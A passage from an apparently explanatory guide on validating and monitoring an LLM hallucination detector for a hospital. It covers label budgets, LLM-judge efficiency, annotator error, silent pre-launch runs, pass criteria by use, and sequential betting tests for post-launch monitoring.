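With very few labels, the intervals can also be too narrow. In a test by Mani and colleagues on protein data with 20 labels, the intervals from the version without splitting contained the true value only 87% of the time. A hospital with several hundred labels risks little by using the method but shouldn't expect it to replace many of those labels.

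Spending human labels on measuring a language-model judge's error rates, and then correcting the judge's verdicts, is often a worse bargain. Choi and colleagues calculated how many labels direct random checking needs for each label that this route needs, in the ideal case of unlimited free verdicts from the judge. In the notation used here, the ratio is

$$\eta = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(R-F)^2}{\left[\pi\sqrt{R(1-R)} + (1-\pi)\sqrt{F(1-F)}\right]^2}$$

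The judge saves labels only if $\eta$ is above 1. That was true for 6 of 56 pairs of models on the multiple-choice questions and for none of the 56 pairs on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but its $\eta$ was 0.25, so the hospital would need four times as many labels with this judge as it would by checking answers directly. The example detector also has an $\eta$ of 0.25 at a base rate of 5%.

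### Mistakes in the human labels

All these intervals assume that the pharmacist is always right. When hallucinations are rare, even a small rate of labelling errors greatly distorts the recall estimate. Suppose she finds all 10 hallucinated answers in the sample of 200 but also marks 2% of the 190 correct answers as hallucinated, which is about 4 more. The detector will flag few of those 4, because they are correct, so its recall will seem to be about 61% when it is really 80%. Labelling more answers won't remove this bias.

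Trained annotators often mislabelled answers on TRIVIA+. Chen and colleagues attribute this to long source material and subtle errors that even careful readers miss, and protocol answers have both. A second person should therefore check every answer that the first reader marked as hallucinated, plus a random sample of those marked correct. The hospital shouldn't recheck only the answers on which the reader and the detector disagree, because that would correct only the reader's mistakes that count against the detector and bias the results in its favour. The readers also shouldn't see the detector's scores, or they may look harder at flagged answers.

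A language model could do some of the labelling if it is independent of the generator. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, a judge that never saw the reference answers agreed with the true labels 91% of the time, and its labels were almost as useful as the true ones for estimating confidence. Such labels would be much less useful for measuring recall if only 5% of answers were hallucinated, because the 9% of labels that are wrong could outnumber the hallucinated answers.

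### Running the detector silently

Before launch, the detector should score real answers for a few weeks without showing anyone its alarms. Real questions differ from those a project team invents, and hidden alarms can't influence what staff do with the answers. The pharmacist's sample should come from this period.

The silent run should start with a check that the detector is connected properly. Sending a few answers with obvious planted errors through the system would catch a fault like the food-ordering assistant's unconnected quality gate. This check can't be used to estimate recall because the planted errors are too easy to detect.

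The hospital should also compute a score that needs no training for the same answers. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, which is the negative logarithm of its perplexity, at least matched trained classifiers on familiar questions and did much better when the questions changed. Those classifiers used only the question, so the result may not apply to detectors that also use the answer. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) trained a small network on a model's hidden states, and the network still ranked answers better than the alternatives did on six datasets it had not trained on. The hospital can't know in advance which result applies to its case. If the trained detector does no better than perplexity on the labelled answers, the hospital has little reason to maintain it.

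A small sample may not show which score is better. With 20 hallucinated answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06. The hospital should test both scores on the same answers, which removes some of the noise from the difference between their AUROCs.

If staff also use the model to summarize patient notes or write letters, each task needs its own labeled sample, because a detector can score well on pooled data by telling the tasks apart rather than by detecting hallucinations. A hospital that can't get enough labels for every task could launch the detector for one task and keep it silent for the others.

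### Pass criteria for different uses

Somebody should write down the pass criterion before seeing any results, because it's easy to decide afterwards that whatever the detector achieved is good enough. The criterion should apply to the unfavourable end of the interval. If the hospital requires at least 60% recall, catching 8 out of 10 hallucinated answers fails, since the interval starts at 49%. Catching 20 out of 25 would just pass.

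How strict the criteria should be depends on what happens to flagged answers. The numbers below are examples, and a hospital would have to choose its own.

| Use | Main danger | Possible pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering answers for human review | Reviewers waste their time | The top-scoring 5% contain at least three times as many errors as a random sample |
| Warning users | Users learn to ignore warnings, or trust whatever has none | At least half of the warnings are real |
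| Blocking answers | Staff lose correct answers or receive wrong ones | At most 1% of released answers are hallucinated, and at most 5% of correct answers are blocked |
| Reporting a hallucination rate | Managers act on a wrong figure | The 95% interval is no wider than ±2 points |

The easiest use of a detector to justify is ordering answers for review. Any useful ranking helps reviewers who would otherwise pick answers at random, and a poor one only wastes their time, provided nobody treats the unread answers as safe.

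At a base rate of 5%, the example detector isn't precise enough for warnings, because only 30% of its alarms are real. The stricter threshold, with 42% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, raises precision to 69%. If 21 of 30 randomly chosen alarms turn out to be real, the confidence interval for precision is 52% to 83%, which just passes. But at this threshold more than half of all errors would reach users without a warning, so the hospital should tell staff that an answer without a warning isn't necessarily safe.

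Blocking needs much stronger evidence. To be 95% confident that at most 1% of released answers are hallucinated, the pharmacist has to read about 300 of them and find no hallucinations, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. The example detector would almost certainly fail this test. It releases 8,650 of the 10,000 answers, and 100 of those released are hallucinated. At that rate of 1.2%, the chance of finding none in 300 is about 3%.

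A strict accuracy target can also leave few answers that a system can accept automatically. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* measured how many answers a system could accept while meeting an accuracy target. The model was right 81% of the time on familiar data and 65% of the time on the six new datasets, so the same threshold gave less accurate results on the new data. The system could accept 39% of the new answers at the loosest of three accuracy targets, but only 9% at the strictest. Those thresholds were set using the labelled test answers, so a deployer without such labels should expect to do worse.

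Reporting a hallucination rate doesn't require a good detector. At a base rate of 5%, about 460 random labels give an interval of ±2 points without any detector. Prediction-powered inference with the example detector reduces the number of labels needed to about 370.

### What published deployments show

*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (2024) is one of the few published accounts of a hallucination detector in daily use. The team first ran a detection-only system and later added one that rewrote the faulty text. Before relying on the system, they had people check its output on 630 bullet points from summaries like those in production. After launch, GPT-4 checked a sample of real traffic, and the paper reports that hallucinations fell over a month, with slower responses as the tradeoff.

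The hospital could follow the same order, starting with detection and adding automatic changes later. The monthly figures are weaker evidence than the human check because GPT-4 may miss the same errors as the system it monitors.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents four cases of fabricated content in a working system of language-model agents. In all four, the system had given the model polluted material, such as error logs stored by mistake or old alerts left in the chat history. A detector that compares answers with the supplied documents could easily pass these fabrications, because the polluted material supports them. The hospital therefore has to check its document store as well as its detector.

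### Monitoring after launch

After launch, reviewing only flagged answers leaves the overall hallucination rate almost unknown. If reviewers read 500 of 10,000 answers and find 150 hallucinated, the overall rate could in principle be anywhere from 1.5% to 96.5%, because nobody has checked the other 9,500. Choi and colleagues derive such bounds for any audit that covers only some of the answers.

Checking a small random sample of unflagged answers helps estimate how often the detector misses hallucinations. If 1.2% of unflagged answers are hallucinated and the pharmacist checks 50 a week, she would expect to find an error in a little under half the weeks. One week's result tells her very little, so she has to pool results over time.

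Checking repeatedly with ordinary significance tests causes false alarms. If the hospital runs a separate test each week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93%. Sequential tests avoid this problem, however often people check the results. One type works like a series of bets against the claim that everything is fine.

Suppose the hospital will tolerate a hallucination rate of 1% among unflagged answers and wants to know quickly if the rate reaches 4%. The hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each hallucinated answer multiplies the stake by $0.04/0.01 = 4$, and each correct answer multiplies it by $0.96/0.99 \approx 0.97$. If the true rate is 1%, the stake stays the same on average, because $0.01 \times 4 + 0.99 \times 0.97 \approx 1$. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. If the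 true rate is 4%, the stake reaches 20 after about 120 labels on average, which takes between two and three weeks.

The test can't reliably detect a rise to 2%, because the stake then shrinks slightly on average. A long run of good weeks also reduces the stake to almost nothing, after which a new fault would take a long time to show. Restarting the test every three months solves this second problem, but each restart allows a 5% chance of a false alarm.

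Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026) add unlabelled data to such a test in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*. In each round, they train a model on a few fresh labels, use it to predict the labels of many other examples, and bet on the predictions. In their experiments, this detected differences with fewer labels than rival methods, even when the predictions were poor. However, the test can only support a conclusion about the hallucination rate if we assume pure label shift. If the hospital's questions or documents change, the test may raise an alarm even though the hallucination rate is the same. The simpler test on labelled answers doesn't need that assumption, so the hospital should use it when deciding whether to switch the detector off.

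The hospital can also watch the share of flagged answers and the average perplexity every day without labels. A sudden jump in either should lead to extra labelling, whatever the sequential test shows.

Some changes justify a new check without waiting for an alarm:

- **A new generator.** A probe that reads the generator's own activations needs retraining. A text-based detector may keep working, but the new model could make different mistakes at a different rate.
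- **A new prompt.** An instruction to give longer answers, for example, gives a sentence-level detector more chances to raise a false alarm.
- **New documents.** Protocols in a different format, such as tables, may be unlike anything in the detector's training data.
- **A new version of the detector.** A cloud provider may update its service without the hospital noticing. Running the old labelled answers through it every month would reveal a change in its scores.

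After any of the first three changes, the old labelled answers no longer represent what the system produces. The hospital should put the detector back into silent mode, or at least stop it from blocking answers, until it meets the original pass criteria on a fresh sample.
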